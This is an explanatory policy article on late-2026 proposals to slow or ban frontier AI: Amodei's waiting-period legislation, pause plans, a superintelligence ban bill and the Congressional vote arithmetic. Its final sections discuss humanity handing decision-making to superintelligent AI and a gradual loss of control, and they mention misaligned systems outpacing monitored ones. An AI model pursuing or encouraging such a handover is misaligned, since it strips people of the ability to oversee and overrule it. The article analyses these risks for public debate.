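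Jones's formula implies that billionaires should be the most cautious of all, because they gain almost nothing from more consumption. If AI company leaders are willing to take large risks, they probably either want something other than consumption, such as power or a longer life, or believe a rival would take the same risk if they stopped.

### From full speed to a ban

| Proposal | Supporters | What it relies on |
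|---|---|---|
| Proceed, with voluntary checks | Trump, Huang, Zuckerberg | Catastrophe is unlikely, or companies will catch their own mistakes |
| Pace development by law | Amodei | A modest slowdown gives safety work enough time |
| Pause the most advanced research now | Christiano | Developers cooperate, and rivals can't steal or match their work |
| Agree an international pause, then proceed under limits | Kokotajlo and his co-authors | The United States and China can check each other, and agree in time |
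| Ban superintelligence | Sanders and Casar, Yudkowsky and Soares | Governments can detect and stop forbidden work |

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing AI enough for safety to keep up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed. Pressure also came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, many of whom worried that it might not be safe to release their companies' internal models or to train more capable ones, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

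On 30 November Amodei published a second part with proposals for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists them:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
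- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

The waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A 90-day wait would slow progress by only a fifth if each generation of models took a year to develop, but by three-quarters if AI had cut development time to one month. A company could partly avoid the limit by making each generation a bigger advance on the last, which could also make each one harder to test.

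Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can make AI safe. Christiano would pause progress in the most advanced algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Unlike Bostrom, he wants to slow down before the most dangerous systems are built, because he doubts that developers could stop in time once those systems exist.

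The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" describes how an international agreement might lead to abundance. It is a recommended course rather than a new forecast, though some readers have taken 2040 as a delayed version of 2027. Twyman, in *The Good News*, an enthusiastic reader's account, summarises its main events:

1. **2030.** The United States and China agree to full transparency about AI research and pause new training runs worldwide. Inspectors check that both sides comply.
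2. **2032.** They allow a limited intelligence explosion with safety restrictions.
3. **2033.** Each American adult receives a dividend of $45,000 from a stake in the AI industry.
4. **2035.** The dividend reaches $1 million.
5. **2036.** People no longer need to work.
6. **2039.** The dividend is $10 million a year, and people trust the machines.

A dividend of $1 million for each of about 270 million adults would cost roughly nine times America's current annual output. Even the slow, careful plan therefore depends on growth far beyond what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect. The plan's timing is a more urgent problem, because the agreement comes three years after the project's latest date for the superhuman AI researcher. This helps explain why Lifland and his colleagues now want an industry-wide pause first.

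Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that their bill would also restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was working. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that much computation, so the limit would cover even systems no more advanced than those of 2023. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so increasingly capable systems would fall below a fixed limit.

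### The objections, and what has changed since October

Trump objects that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". AP reports that he also regards the industry as vital for global competition and the American stock market. Huang argued in June 2025 that the way to develop AI safely is to do it in the open. Zuckerberg implied in September 2026 that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported.

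Meta's delay shows that a company can act alone, but it doesn't remove the pressure from less careful competitors. Huang's point about openness is a reasonable objection to trusting a company's private assurances, and Amodei's embedded evaluators partly address it. Publishing the methods would also help anyone who wanted to build a dangerous system. All three objectors would lose money or political support if AI investment collapsed, though that doesn't make them wrong.

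The argument about China is stronger, and Amodei uses it too, but it depends on America keeping any lead it gains. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks China may already be stealing American models. If so, faster American research would also speed up China's, and better security would protect the lead more reliably than moving faster would.

Companies have taken some precautions since October. Anthropic says it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, but by early December it had released a new leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's delay is useful if researchers use it well, but it doesn't slow later development. In its filing for its stock market debut, Anthropic told investors that each new version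 of Claude directly speeds up development of the next.

The main federal agreement is still the September accord between Trump and the heads of six companies, including Huang and Zuckerberg. AP describes it as largely voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits. Congress has several stronger bills before it. One, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

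Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even a bill that every Democrat supported would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks better security at AI companies and tighter chip export controls could win enough support, but a strong general law probably could not yet. He also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, so lawmakers who want to slow it down have public support.

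### Would handing over power be a loss of control?

On 25 November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic believe humanity should one day surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It cited a company slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei called it absurd the same day to attribute this view to him. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his argument that people have always defended autocracy by claiming it makes better decisions, and that the case against it applies equally to government by AI.

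Rival executives had been making similar statements. Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for people's agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", and Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Amodei accused some of his rivals of repeating slogans without changing their products. But in late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order people around. He may not have wanted this, but the prediction is hard to reconcile with people staying in charge.

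Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern from letting it do a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. A better test for loss of control is probably whether people can take the decision back. A hospital that lets AI plan treatments keeps control while its doctors can overrule the plans. If the doctors forget how to plan treatments themselves, or would lose every patient to a rival hospital by doing so, they still have the formal power to overrule the AI but can't use it in practice. A society could reach that point gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, without ever voting to let machines govern.

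Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that no AI company has a workable plan to prevent a handover of control to AI. Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control, hopes that closely monitored, aligned AI systems can keep ahead of misaligned ones, but thinks people will lose control on the present course. Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids a handover without doing something at least as bad. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* similarly objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all. Elected governments could already stop the companies but have so far chosen not to.

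In the one-off gamble, a comfortable life under machine rule counts as a complete success. At a risk aversion of 2, tenfold wealth adds only 0.9 to a life worth 6, or 15%. If losing self-government would take away more than 15% of what someone's life is worth today, they should refuse the bargain even if AI were certain to kill nobody. They would find an offer of another 1,400 years of life much harder to refuse.
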